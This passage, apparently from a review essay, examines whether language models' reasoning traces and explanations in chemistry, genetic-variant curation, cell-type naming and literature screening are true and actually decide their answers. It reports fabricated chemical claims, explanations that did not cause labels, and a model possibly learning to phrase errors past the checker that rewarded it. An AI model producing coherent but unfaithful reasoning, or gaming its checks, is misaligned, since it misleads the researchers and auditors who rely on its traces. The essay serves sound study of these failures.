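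As ether0's accuracy rose, its traces got worse and began to include invented chemical names, stray brackets and passages in other alphabets. Between two stages of training, Narayanan and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to filter out the worst traces. After it removed those with Arabic characters, ether0 began to produce traces with Cyrillic ones, so they added a rule to detect other scripts. They instructed GPT-4.1 not to analyse the accuracy of scientific claims or compare the structures in the trace with the answer. The filter therefore selected for tidy text, and a fabricated claim could pass if it was spelled correctly.

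Five experts then rated 15 traces each. Four had doctorates in chemistry or chemical engineering, and the fifth was a doctoral candidate. They scored their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5: that the trace contained no contrived or performative reasoning; that the model had reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps (labelled "faithful"); and that the trace showed exploration, such as backtracking. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, the experts found the reasoning "generally coherent" and thought it led logically from question to answer.

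None of the three statements addressed whether the chemistry was true, and the second concerned something that no reader can see, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued. Li and colleagues later found that the best of the four models fabricated about one claim in seven, so ether0 must have fabricated at least that proportion. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests that a coherent trace can easily contain groups that aren't in the molecule.

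An invented term can also be useful. In one trace that Narayanan and colleagues annotated, ether0 had to identify azaleatin, a plant compound that is quercetin with an extra methyl group. The trace never uses the real name, but calls the compound "quercetin-C" and reaches the correct structure. A name check would reject "quercetin-C", although the term may have helped ether0 keep track of a partly worked-out molecule.

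### Changing the trace, then the question

False claims can accompany right answers if the claims don't affect the answer. Li and colleagues tested whether they do, using questions that the models had answered correctly. They replaced the functional groups named in the trace with wrong ones and had the model answer again from the altered text. The model always took the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the result. In other runs they substituted synonyms, swapped in the whole trace from a different molecule, or corrupted the group in the input instead of the trace.

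| Change, Chem-R | Responses tested | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for groups named in the trace | about 4,950, three tasks | 2.3% |
| Wrong groups in the trace | about 4,950, three tasks | 7% |
| Whole trace from another molecule | about 4,950, three tasks | about 30% |
| Wrong groups in the trace | 669 | 5.1% (34) |
| Wrong group in the input | the same 669 | 41.3% (276) |
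| Wrong groups in the trace | those with a drafted SMILES | 5.7% |
| Wrong structure in place of the draft | those with a drafted SMILES | 11.4% |

The comparison on 669 responses is the cleanest, because both changes were made to the same cases. Corrupting the input changed 41.3% of answers, while corrupting the trace changed 5.1%. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake when the input is corrupted, because a good model should write a different molecule if the description specifies an amine instead of an acid. The 41.3% shows how much the name of a group can matter when the answer depends on it, and the 5.1% is small by comparison.

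A second measurement supported the same conclusion. Li and colleagues changed one group in either the trace or the description and recorded how much less probable the correct answer became. Its log-probability per token fell by an average of 0.0007 when they changed the trace and 0.20 when they changed the description. For a 30-token answer, the first drop would multiply its probability by about 0.98, and the second by about 0.0025.

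The model may have ignored the group in the trace only because it could read the same group in the description. Li and colleagues separated claims that repeated the input from claims that the model had derived itself, and found almost no effect for either. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the test left the rest of the trace unchanged, including any SMILES fragments that already contained the right group. The name of a group could have influenced one of those fragments when the model first wrote the trace, and this experiment would not detect that because the model rewrote only the answer. The results show that the named groups had little direct effect on the final step.

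Replacing the whole trace with reasoning about a different molecule had more effect. It made about 30% of the correct answers wrong, so something in the original trace was useful. But about 70% stayed correct, which means Chem-R could usually get the right answer from the question even with an irrelevant trace.

The trace contributed to the answer partly by supplying a rough structure. Chem-R often writes pieces of SMILES in its trace before it gives the final string. When Li and colleagues replaced such a draft with a valid but wrong structure and left the prose alone, 11.4% of correct answers became wrong, twice as many as when they corrupted the named groups. The wrong structure did more harm than a blank placeholder, so the content of the draft influenced the answer. The effect was almost the same, 11.5%, in traces that contained only part of the final molecule, so the model was not just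 copying a finished answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that the trace serves as a scratchpad but its prose is unreliable. The sentences that a chemist would read as the explanation are often false and have little effect on the answer. Fragments that hardly look like an explanation do help to build the answer. This seems right for Chem-R, though the fragments probably help only modestly, since almost nine in ten correct answers stayed correct when the draft was corrupted. The evidence for the other models is weaker. ChemDFM-R drafts a SMILES in only 8% of its correct traces, and its answers appear to depend more on words for ring frameworks and positions. For ether0, Li and colleagues calculated how sensitive the answer is to each token but did not test what happens when the drafts are altered.

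### Rewarding true claims

When training rewards only the answer, a model earns the same reward for an answer whether its trace is true or false. The history of Chem-R fits this. In the general model it was built from, 34.7% of claimed groups were fabricated. Training on worked chemistry examples cut that rate to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning on answers alone left it at 22.6%.

Li and colleagues continued training Chem-R on 80,000 further examples with a different reward:

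reward = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · answer · [trace is clean] + 0.4 · (1 − H/100) + 0.2 · grounded

The bracket equals 1 if the checker finds no fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer gets no reward for correctness if its trace names even one group that the molecule lacks. *H* is an overall hallucination score for the trace and the answer. The last term rewards the model for naming groups that the checker can verify, up to five, which discourages it from avoiding fabrications by making no claims.

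The fabrication rate fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of performance. Between 84% and 91% of traces were clean, depending on the type of task. But the same checker supplied the reward and measured the result, so the model could have learned to phrase its errors in ways the rules don't recognise. Detecting this would require a reader to look for claims the checker missed. Li and colleagues also trained only one such model, once, and call it a proof of concept.

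After retraining, the claims in the prose were more accurate but had less effect on the answer. Corrupting the named groups changed 5.7% of correct answers that included a draft before retraining, and 1.8% afterwards. Over the same training, the effect of corrupting the draft rose from 11.4% to 31.9%.

A likely reason is the order in which the retrained model writes its traces. The complete answer appeared in 22% of them, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may commit to a structure early so that later claims about groups can agree with it. Such claims would be true because they describe a structure already on the page, but they wouldn't be the model's reasons for choosing it. The retrained traces give a chemist better evidence about the molecule, but she would learn more about how the model reached its answer by comparing the drafts with the final structure than by reading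 the sentences around them.

### Steps that software carries out

Two of the same authors have since tried to make the reasoning steps produce the answer. In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), a model writes commands in a small formal language instead of free prose, and software carries them out on a stored molecule. The software relies on Lean, a program mathematicians use to check proofs line by line. A command may change the molecule, for example by adding an atom, or assert something about it, such as the number of carbons. If a command fails its check, the software rejects it and leaves the molecule as it was. In one example, the model attaches a methyl group to ethanol to make 1-propanol, then asserts a wrong number of carbons, which the software rejects.

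Li and Bian tried this with Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, on 3,300 description-to-molecule questions, and allowed up to eight revisions when the software rejected a trace. The software accepted the final trace for 2,608 of the questions.

| | Correct molecule | Wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepted every step | 1,075 | 1,533 |
| Software did not accept the trace | 17 | 675 |

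Almost every correct answer now had a fully checked trace, unlike Chem-R's, but 59% of the fully checked traces led to the wrong molecule. The software can only enforce requirements the model has written down, and the model often turned only part of the description into requirements. A trace that correctly describes lowering a property passes even if the question asked to raise it. When a question translates directly into a check, nearly all accepted traces give correct answers. For example, 444 of 467 did so on questions that specified how many atoms of each kind a molecule should have.

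This approach shows more reliably than prose whether the stated steps produced the result, because the software derives the final molecule from those steps. But one command introduces a complete candidate molecule at once. A trace that uses this command shows that the candidate is chemically possible, but not how the model arrived at it.

The MHRA's rule that repeated processing must stay visible applies to the revisions too, because many of them got a trace accepted without correcting its answer. Between the second and eighth revisions, the share of accepted traces on these questions rose from 67.3% to 79.0%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 31.1% to 33.1%. Li and Bian explain that the later revisions mostly repaired the stated requirements.

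### From molecules to labels

Checking claims is easier when the answer is a label such as "toxic" or "soluble", because the molecule is in the question and software can compare each chemical group claimed in the trace with it directly. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on labels. It tested eight recent models on tasks that include deciding whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. The models had to fill in a fixed template, with an entry at each step that software could check.

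GPT-5.2 answered 90.7% of these questions correctly, but only 23.3% of its traces passed all the checks on chemical validity and consistency. One wrong entry fails the whole trace, so most individual entries may well have been right. Correct labels still came with faulty steps far more often than Chem-R's correct molecules came with fabricated groups, although the two rates measure different things.

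The finding about drafts may not apply to classification. A fragment of SMILES can help a model write a longer SMILES, but a model that only has to choose between "toxic" and "non-toxic" has no structure to build. Its trace might still contain useful intermediate work, such as a count of rings, or it might have no effect on the label. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show which is true, because all twelve of their tasks asked for a molecule or a description.

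A trace that cites a nitro group as the reason for a "toxic" label contains two claims, that the group is present and that it makes the molecule toxic. Software that searches for functional groups can check the first claim but not the second. *FGBench* (2025) addresses the second with 625,000 questions that connect particular groups, and their positions, to eight molecular properties.

Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *ChemExplain*, isolate the second claim more sharply. Each of their 1,180 questions shows a structure, states an effect that chemists have observed, and offers four explanations. All four name features that are in the structure, so a search for the named groups would pass every one. In one question about why a rhenium compound is durable and efficient, the wrong options cite its bromide, carbonyl groups and zinc core. The correct explanation comes from the paper that reported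 the compound.

GPT-5.4 chose correctly 78.6% of the time. A chemist read its traces for 140 wrong answers and concluded that in 100 of them the model had identified the relevant features and had the relevant chemical knowledge but picked the wrong feature as the cause. Because a trace may not show what went wrong, Chen, Baker and colleagues also added expert-checked descriptions of the structures and the chemistry to the prompts. This corrected most of the errors the chemist had attributed to misreading or missing knowledge, but most of the other 100 errors remained.

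Most of the model's mistakes were therefore about causes, which an automatic check of the structure can't verify. To find out whether the nitro group makes a molecule toxic, a chemist would have to test a version without it or find a published experiment that did.

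## Gene variants and cell types: reasons checked against papers and databases

Researchers have tested the effects of many genetic variants in experiments and published the results, and the experts who classify variants cite these papers in their records. A model's reasons can therefore be compared with both the cited paper and the expert's reasons.

### What a human record contains

A genetic variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference sequence. Specialists called curators sort variants into five classes, from "pathogenic" (disease-causing) to "benign", with "uncertain significance" in the middle. The standard guidelines come from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP).

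Under these guidelines, a curator first gives each piece of evidence a code, and rules then combine the codes into a class. In the code PS3, P means the evidence points towards "pathogenic", S means it is strong, and 3 identifies the kind of evidence, here laboratory experiments that show damage. BS3 is the benign counterpart, for experiments that show no damage. Curators can also raise or lower a code's strength. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026), a system for hearing-loss variants, uses a formula in which one strong code counts as much as four "supporting" ones, so a mistake about strength can change the class.

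ClinGen, a project of the US National Institutes of Health, publishes thousands of such records. Many contain the code, the cited paper and a short explanation by the curator. Records written by people also contain mistakes. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues reviewed 90 random entries from CIViC, a public database of cancer variants, and found that seven needed correction (*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, 2025).

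Biologists also use evidence to name cell types. They measure which genes are active in thousands of single cells, and software groups cells with similar activity into clusters. A biologist then names each cluster from its marker genes, which are especially active in one type of cell. A good record lists the markers and their sources, but *GPTBioInsightor* (Huang, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria for naming clusters as often implicit and undocumented.

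### Model explanations beside curators' explanations

*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) turns ClinGen records into three tasks for language models, using only papers whose full text is freely available. In the first task, a model reads a paper and chooses the evidence code for a given variant and disease (205 test cases). In the second, it decides whether a paper meets a given code (242 cases). In the third, it extracts experiments that connect a gene with a disease and scores their strength (336 cases).

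The eight models, among them GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were much better at identifying the direction of the evidence than the exact code. In the first task, where each model made five attempts per case, 86% of GPT-4o's codes had the right direction, while the highest score for exact codes was 42%, by o4-mini. In the second task, many of the models answered "met" about two thirds of the time, although the curators had done so in only 43% of cases.

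These models are more than a year old, and newer ones extract facts from papers well. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction from full‐text human genetics* reports accuracy above 90% for several, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, on papers already known to be relevant. Choosing a code also requires judging whether the facts are sufficient, which that benchmark doesn't cover.

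Queen and colleagues tested whether correct codes came with correct reasons by comparing three models' explanations for their correctly coded answers with the curator's. Another language model judged whether each pair of explanations referred to the same piece of evidence and drew the same conclusion from it. Agreement ranged from 48.6% for GPT-4o without worked examples to 70.4% for GPT-4o with 30 examples.

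For between 30% and 51% of the right codes, the judge did not match the model's explanation to the curator's. Queen and colleagues write in their abstract that models "often hallucinate or misinterpret results" even when the code is right. They acknowledge that their method can't show how often this happens, because a model may have a valid alternative reading. If a paper reports two experiments that both justify PS3, the curator might cite one and the model the other.

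The judge was also too lenient. Queen and colleagues reviewed 40 answers by hand with the help of a medical trainee. The judge accepted every pair of explanations that the reviewers considered a match, but it rejected only 45% of the pairs that they considered different. If it accepted the other 55% everywhere, then:

measured agreement = true agreement + 0.55 · (1 − true agreement)

A measured rate of 70.4% would then mean true agreement of about 34%. The same formula turns the 48.6% into an impossible negative number, so error rates from 40 answers are too rough for an exact correction. They still suggest that the published rates are too high. When given the paper itself, the judge rejected even fewer of the false matches and missed some true ones.

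Some of GPT-4o's improvement with examples may also come from style. The examples were ClinGen explanations without the papers, and Queen and colleagues suggest that the models learned from them to write like ClinGen curators. That would make the judge more likely to find a match, even if the model had not read the paper any better.

Reisle and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts check explanations directly against the evidence. Each model received a claim about a cancer variant and passages from a paper, and labeled the passages as supporting the claim, refuting it or not settling it. The experts rated 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations as helpful with at most minor problems, and found major problems in 14%, such as contradicting the evidence or making an illogical inference. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen, which was in the claim but not among the study's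 drugs.

The most accurate model did not give the best explanations. A small Llama model that Reisle and colleagues had trained on the task chose the right label 89% of the time, against 74% for GPT-4.1, but the experts found fewer than half of the Llama model's explanations helpful. Picking a model by accuracy would have given more correct labels but worse audit records. The prompt also told every model to write the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the label.

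Judging explanations is hard for people too. The experts initially agreed on only 60% of their tags, and Reisle and colleagues had to re-examine every response before reporting results.

### One variant, from paper to code

All of these comparisons assume that the paper is about the right variant. Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, treat that as a separate question. Their program, AcmGENTIC, searches for papers that test a given variant in the laboratory and drafts a report for a curator on whether PS3 or BS3 applies.

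One of their sample reports concerns a variant in TLR3, a gene for a protein that helps cells detect viruses. The variant has at least four names. It is rs121434431 in one database and a change from C to T at position 186083346 of chromosome 4. The third name, c.1660C>T, refers to letter 1660 of the gene's coding sequence. Three letters specify one amino acid, so letter 1660 begins the 554th triplet. The change replaces the amino acid proline with serine there, so the fourth name is p.Pro554Ser, which many papers would shorten to P554S.

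Now suppose that a patient has a different change one letter along, c.1661C>T, which replaces the same proline with leucine. A model has to choose a code for the patient's variant from an invented paper about P554S, and the work goes like this:

1. The model finds the experiment. Cells with P554S did not respond to a viral signal, and cells with the normal gene did.
2. It settles the direction. The variant damaged the protein's function, so the code is PS3 and not BS3.
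3. It settles the strength, which depends on how well the experimenters validated their test, for example by trying it on variants with known effects.
4. It writes the reason: "Cells carrying the Pro554 mutant lost their response to the viral signal, while normal cells kept it."

A curator who compared that sentence with the paper would find it true, and PS3 is the right direction for such a result, but the sentence doesn't show that the paper tested a different variant. The cells had serine at position 554, while the patient has leucine, whose effect the paper never tested. The model made the mistake before the first step, when it accepted the paper as being about the patient's variant.

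AcmGENTIC first makes the model list the names in the paper that correspond to the target variant and grade the match as exact, plausible despite unusual notation, or inferred because the paper tests only one variant. If the model finds no match, it should return "not clear" instead of a code. AcmGENTIC's report includes the matched names, so in the TLR3 example a curator could see "Pro554" beside "p.Pro554Leu" and ask which amino acid replaced the proline. A stricter design would require an exact quotation, as some paper-screening systems do.

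Matching names isn't always enough, because papers contain misprints. Reisle and colleagues describe a paper that gave a variant as S80I in one place and S80N everywhere else. Gemini 2.5 used the DNA triplet to identify S80N as correct.

Saadat and Fellay tested their procedure on 466 pairs of variants and papers from ClinGen. gpt-4o-mini failed to match 26% of the pairs, and o4-mini failed to match 30%. Curators had already linked every paper to its variant, so in most of these failures the model missed relevant evidence. The test included no deliberate mismatches, such as a paper about a different variant of the same gene, so it doesn't measure how often a model would accept the wrong variant, which is the error the matching step is meant to prevent.

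For the matched pairs, Saadat and Fellay checked whether the model chose the same direction as the curators. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 339 | 323 |
| Pairs for which the model chose a direction | 337 | 296 |
| Curators' PS3 cases that the model also called PS3 | 299 of 302 | 261 of 267 |
| Curators' BS3 cases that the model also called BS3 (specificity) | 13 of 35 (0.371) | 24 of 29 (0.828) |
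| Accuracy | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The accuracy figures make both models look better than they are, since a program that always answered PS3 would score about 90%. The difference between the models is clearer in the BS3 cases, where gpt-4o-mini reported damage for 22 of 35 variants that the curators considered functionally normal, and o4-mini did so for five of 29. Part of o4-mini's advantage may come from declining to answer more often, but if it had answered six more BS3 cases and got them all wrong, its specificity would still be 0.69.

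Both models graded the strength of the evidence on a four-level scale, and were correct only about a third of the time. Saadat and Fellay explain that strength depends on controls and calibration, which papers often describe in figures or supplementary files. They recommend that curators treat a model's strength grade as a hypothesis to check.

Saadat and Fellay also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each model's summary matched the curator's text, from 1 to 5. The two models received similar scores, despite their very different specificity. There were so few BS3 cases that even serious errors on them would barely change the overall distribution of scores. They don't report comparing GPT-4.1's ratings with human ratings.

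### Naming cells, with an "audit-ready trail"

Huang and colleagues make a larger claim for their cell-naming tool, GPTBioInsightor. They write that it describes how it reached each conclusion and gives reviewers an "audit-ready trail". The tool calls a language model in three roles. In the first, the model drafts a list of plausible cell types for the tissue. In the second, it proposes labels based on the cluster's active genes, the biological processes those genes suggest and the user's description of the sample. In the third, it scores and ranks the labels.

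Under the scoring rubric, a candidate cell type can earn up to 45 points for matching marker genes and loses 30 if the cluster expresses genes that the cell type shouldn't. It can lose another 30 if it makes no biological sense in that tissue. The user receives three candidates per cluster, each with a score, key markers and written reasoning.

Huang and colleagues tested GPTBioInsightor's labels on an existing benchmark that covers five species. A label scored 1 for a full match with the reference, 0.5 for a related or broader type and 0 for a mismatch. GPTBioInsightor outperformed four other methods on average, but it proposed three candidates for each cluster and only the best one counted. This favors it over tools that give one label, because a biologist with a new dataset doesn't know which of the three to pick.

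In the paper's first case study, on a standard set of about 2,700 blood cells, GPTBioInsightor's labels matched the manual ones. In the second, on a pancreatic cancer dataset, it improved on some of the original researchers' labels. They had called one cluster "stellate cells", partly because of the gene ACTA2. GPTBioInsightor labelled it activated stellate cells or cancer-associated fibroblasts, on the grounds that resting stellate cells don't normally express ACTA2. It also identified as cancerous a cluster that the researchers had first called "ductal 2" and later found to be cancer.

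The ACTA2 argument is useful because a biologist can check in the data that the cluster expresses the gene, and in the literature that resting stellate cells don't. Neither check would show that the model chose the label because of ACTA2, since the prompt also included the user's description of the sample, which could suggest cancer-associated cells by itself. For the "ductal 2" cluster, the model could have learned the answer in training, because the paper on this dataset appeared in 2019 and the case study used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

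Huang and colleagues validated only the agreement between labels. They did not measure how many statements in the written reasoning are true, or whether changing the reasoning would change the label. The reasoning trail gives an auditor a lot of material to check, but nobody has yet audited a sample of it.

*Objectively Evaluating the Reliability of Cell Type Annotation Using LLM-Based Strategies* (2024) describes a simple automatic check of this kind. After GPT-4 names a cluster, the software asks it for 15 marker genes of that cell type and looks them up in the data. The label passes if at least four of the genes are each expressed by more than 60% of the cells. If it fails, the model receives the results and revises its answer. This tests the label against the actual cells, but the model lists the genes after choosing the label, so they don't record how it made the choice. Related cell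 types also share markers, so a wrong label could pass.

In *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes three cell types for a set of marker genes. The software then looks up those genes in CellxGene, a database with measurements from over 41 million cells, and picks the cell type in which they are most active on average.

In one example from human fat tissue, the correct label was pericyte, a cell that wraps around small blood vessels. A tool that relied on GPT alone labelled it a fibroblast. Evidence from the database alone favoured mural cells, a broader category, because several cell types had similarly high activity. The model shortlisted fibroblast, pericyte and adipocyte, and the database evidence favoured pericyte among those three.

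Across nine datasets with 303 cell types, the combination agreed with the original studies' manual labels more often than either part alone. The agreement would be partly circular if CellxGene contains some of the same datasets. Still, the last step is unusually well recorded, because anyone can look up the three averages and see why one candidate won. There is no such record of why the model shortlisted those three types in the first step, and if the right type isn't among them, the lookup can't add it.

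### Whether the cited evidence decided the label

The tests in these studies answer different questions, and few of them concern the cause of the label.

| Study or system | Compared with experts | Reasons checked against the source | Test of what influenced the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGBENCH | Codes and explanations | No | Removed the paper |
| Reisle and colleagues | Labels | Yes, by experts | None |
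| AcmGENTIC | Direction, strength and summaries | No | None |
| GPTBioInsightor | Labels, best of three | No | None |
| CellTypeAgent | Labels | Database tests the label, not a written reason | Compared results with and without the database |
| OtoVCE | Final class, for 50 variants | Only that the cited papers exist | Removed a cue from the prompt |

Queen and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised ClinGen's answers. In one run, they replaced each paper's text with its number in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. In another, they replaced it with a random paper's number. The table gives the share of the models' codes that were right.

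| | Direction: full paper, own number, random number | Exact code: full paper, own number, random number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86%, 84%, 46% | 38%, 15%, 6% |
| Llama 4 | 84%, 75%, 77% | 36%, 19%, 14% |
| o4-mini | 74%, 88%, 85% | 42%, 24%, 20% |

All three models got far fewer exact codes right without the paper, so the text helped them identify the kind of evidence. But o4-mini did better on the direction without the paper than with it, even when the number belonged to an unrelated paper. Queen and colleagues suggest that the models may already have learned in training how experts classify the variant.

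This is a problem for anyone who reads the explanation as a record of why the model gave its answer. If o4-mini cites an experiment as its reason for calling the evidence pathogenic, the experiment may be real and relevant, but the model might have chosen the same direction from the variant's name alone. Getting the same direction after erasing the paper doesn't prove that the model relied only on the name, because the paper may still have influenced the original answer even if the name was enough.

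Curations published after the models' training data ended allow a rough test of whether the models relied on memory. On these, the share of GPT-4o's codes with the right direction fell from 90% to 33%. The drop is consistent with the model having recalled known variants, but the newer cases are few, and 33% is worse than random guessing achieved on the full set, so something else about the newer cases must have made them difficult.

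Ye and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the papers the same and changing the prompt. In OtoVCE, one model predicts how a variant might damage the protein, and that prediction goes into the prompt for a language model, which grades the evidence in retrieved papers and cites them. A rule engine then assigns the class, and its calculation serves as a record of how it did so. On 1,930 uncertain variants, the language model cited 7.1 times as many papers with the prediction in the prompt as without it. Its evidence grades also separated harmful from harmless variants better, with the AUC rising from 0.537 to 0.715 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

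The cue made the evidence grades more useful, but it also meant that the list of citations depended on the prompt's wording as well as the literature. Ye and colleagues leave open why the cue had this effect. A curator who saw only the citations would not know that the same model, given the same papers, had cited far fewer when the prompt did not name a mechanism.

All 3,185 papers that the model cited exist in PubMed, so none of the references were invented. This was worth checking, although the retrieval software had supplied the papers. The check doesn't establish that any of them supports the grade attached to it.

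Supplied text can also have too much influence. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues added passages from the literature to CellTypeAgent's prompts, its labels got worse. Many papers give marker genes only in figures or supplementary tables, so the passages were often poor evidence, and the models relied on them heavily at the expense of what they had learned in training. Citations to these passages would have shown what influenced the labels, but the reasons they recorded would often have been poor.

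A more direct test for variants would keep the variant's name but reverse the result in the paper, so that a protein reported as damaged is instead reported as working normally. A model that relies on the experiment should then switch from PS3 to BS3. If it stayed with PS3, a curator would know that the model had not based the code on the experimental result cited in its explanation. None of these studies reports such a test.

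## Screening papers and trial criteria: reasons tied to exact quotations

A systematic review tries to find and combine every study that answers a question, such as whether a treatment works. The reviewers write down inclusion and exclusion criteria and search databases broadly. They then screen the titles and abstracts of the results and read the full text of whatever remains. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records. On average, the reviewers kept about 3% of the records.

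Reviewers therefore reject nearly everything they find, and a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong inclusion. Someone reading the full text will usually notice an irrelevant paper, but nobody looks again at a relevant paper that was rejected, and the review may reach the wrong conclusion without it. An outsider who asks why a particular study is missing needs a reason she can check. PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, has reviewers count the full-text reports they excluded for each reason.

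Language models can wrongly reject many relevant papers. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, ran nine models on 34,528 papers from 24 reviews, and on average the models rejected nearly half of the relevant papers. Kataoka and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to include a paper when in doubt, and it missed only four relevant papers among 16,645 records from five medical reviews. But on another dataset, where 3.0 found 96.1% of the relevant papers, every later Gemini Flash model they tried found fewer, and version 3.8 found 88.9%.

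### Quotations that software can check

In the loosest design, the model writes a free-text explanation for each label and people inspect a sample, as in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026). The inspectors have to find the basis for each explanation themselves. In a stricter design, the model must copy the passage that supports its label, and a program searches the source for that exact string. The search needs no expert, takes almost no compute, and catches any quotation the model invented or altered.

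Systems differ in what they do when a quotation can't be found. The screening system *ReviewPilot* (2026) prompts the model for the deciding rule and a verbatim excerpt. If the rule doesn't match one of the review's criteria or the program can't find the excerpt, the system flags the exclusion for a person to check, but the paper stays excluded until then. If nobody checks the flags, an invented quotation can keep a paper out of the review. In *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management*, a review that used GPT-5.5 for screening, a person checked every record the model excluded. This is safer, but it saves much less labour.

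Exact quotations work better for excluding a paper because of something it states than because of something it lacks. A model can quote "children aged 6 to 12" to exclude a paper from a review of adults. If a study had no control group, the model can at best quote the description of the study and leave the reader to notice what is missing. Abstracts also rarely mention the year or place of publication, so Huotala and colleagues removed such criteria when they rewrote the rules for seven of their reviews.

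### Two hundred cancer trials

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) measured how the quotation requirement affects a classifier. They asked three models whether each of 200 randomised cancer trials from six major journals had admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both, or neither. The models saw only the title and abstract and could answer "unclear". The reference labels came from two people who had also consulted the full papers.

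Each of the three models classified every abstract three times with a prompt that asked only for a label, and three times with one that also asked for a supporting quotation. A program accepted a quotation only if it matched an unbroken string in the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. Each model then judged whether the quotations, including its own, supported their labels.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
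|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Runs with a quotation | 84.3% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Runs with a genuine quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions with a quotation that the judges considered supported | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

The accuracy figures are based on the majority label from three runs. "Unclear" appears to count as an error, which would explain much of GPT-5.2's low score, since it gave that answer most often. Only Claude's six-point drop was statistically significant. A team that has tested a label-only prompt still can't assume the same accuracy after adding a field for quotations, because the new prompt may produce different labels.

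About 96% to 99% of the quotations that the models returned were genuine, but a genuine quotation was little indication that the label was right. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the predictions that passed the string search, their main performance measure, macro-F1 (which weights all classes equally and has a maximum of 1), barely changed. For Claude, it fell from 0.777 to 0.774. The search removed so few predictions that the score could hardly have changed much.

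Irrelevant quotations were a bigger problem than invented ones. The judging models, which saw only a label and its quotation, rated between about half and four fifths of the predictions as supported, depending on which model had classified and which one judged. Gemini had the most accurate labels but the least convincing quotations. Similarly, the most accurate model in Reisle and colleagues' study of cancer variants gave poor explanations.

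The judges' verdicts helped to find errors. Claude's macro-F1 rose to between 0.86 and 0.92 on the predictions the judges accepted. But no expert checked the verdicts, and the language-model judge in CGBENCH accepted more than half of the explanation pairs that human reviewers considered different. A judge that sees only one sentence also has little basis for assessing a label such as "localised only", which also means that patients with metastases could not join.

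A model can accurately quote a relevant passage from an abstract and still mislabel the trial, because the abstract may be incomplete. In seven of the 200 trials, the first annotator had chosen "metastatic" because the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full paper showed that the trial had also admitted patients with localised disease. The models' most common error was also to choose "metastatic" when the answer was "both".

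### A true quotation that did not decide the label

Windisch and colleagues describe the required output as a label line and a quotation line. If the model writes the quotation after the label, the quotation can't have caused the label. Even a quotation written first might not have influenced the label.

Suppose a review asks whether home exercise prevents falls in people aged 65 or over. The abstract of one paper, "Home exercise and falls: a pilot trial", includes the sentence "We randomised 240 adults aged 60 and over." The model quotes "adults aged 60 and over" and excludes the paper under the age criterion. The program finds the phrase in the abstract, and a reviewer compares it with the criterion and agrees with the exclusion.

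Suppose someone changes "60" to "65" in the record and runs the model again, and the model still excludes the paper. They then restore the original age and delete "pilot" from the title, and the model includes it. The age was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the exclusion. The exclusion depended on the word "pilot", although the review has no rule against pilot trials.

The harm may be small for this paper, because the age criterion gives the reviewers their own reason to exclude it. But the next pilot trial may have enrolled only people over 70. The model would exclude that one too, and would quote whatever phrase came closest to fitting a criterion. A reviewer who checked the exclusions one at a time would see a different, reasonable quotation each time, and might never notice that all the papers were pilot trials.

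The string search proves that the passage exists, so a person can judge whether it justifies the exclusion. If she decides it does, the reviewers can defend the exclusion on that ground, whether or not the model relied on the passage. The search doesn't prove that it did. Windisch and colleagues didn't test this, for example by removing the quoted sentence and asking for the label again.

### Clear explanations and missed papers

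*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, August 2025) describes a system in which software, not the language model, chooses the passages. The software divides a paper into overlapping passages of three to five sentences. It calculates how much closer each passage is in meaning to the inclusion criteria than to the exclusion criteria, then uses fixed rules to turn the result into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1-mini receives the highest-scoring passages, answers yes, no or maybe for the relevant criterion, and writes a short explanation. A "no" lowers the passage's score or marks it as uncertain, and the software combines the scores into a decision on the whole paper.

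The language model can't invent the passages, because the software copies them from the paper before the model sees them. The software logs each passage's position and every score. However, the explanation covers only GPT-4.1-mini's assessment of a passage, not the calculation that selected that passage.

Three expert reviewers tried the system in a pilot study. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

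kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

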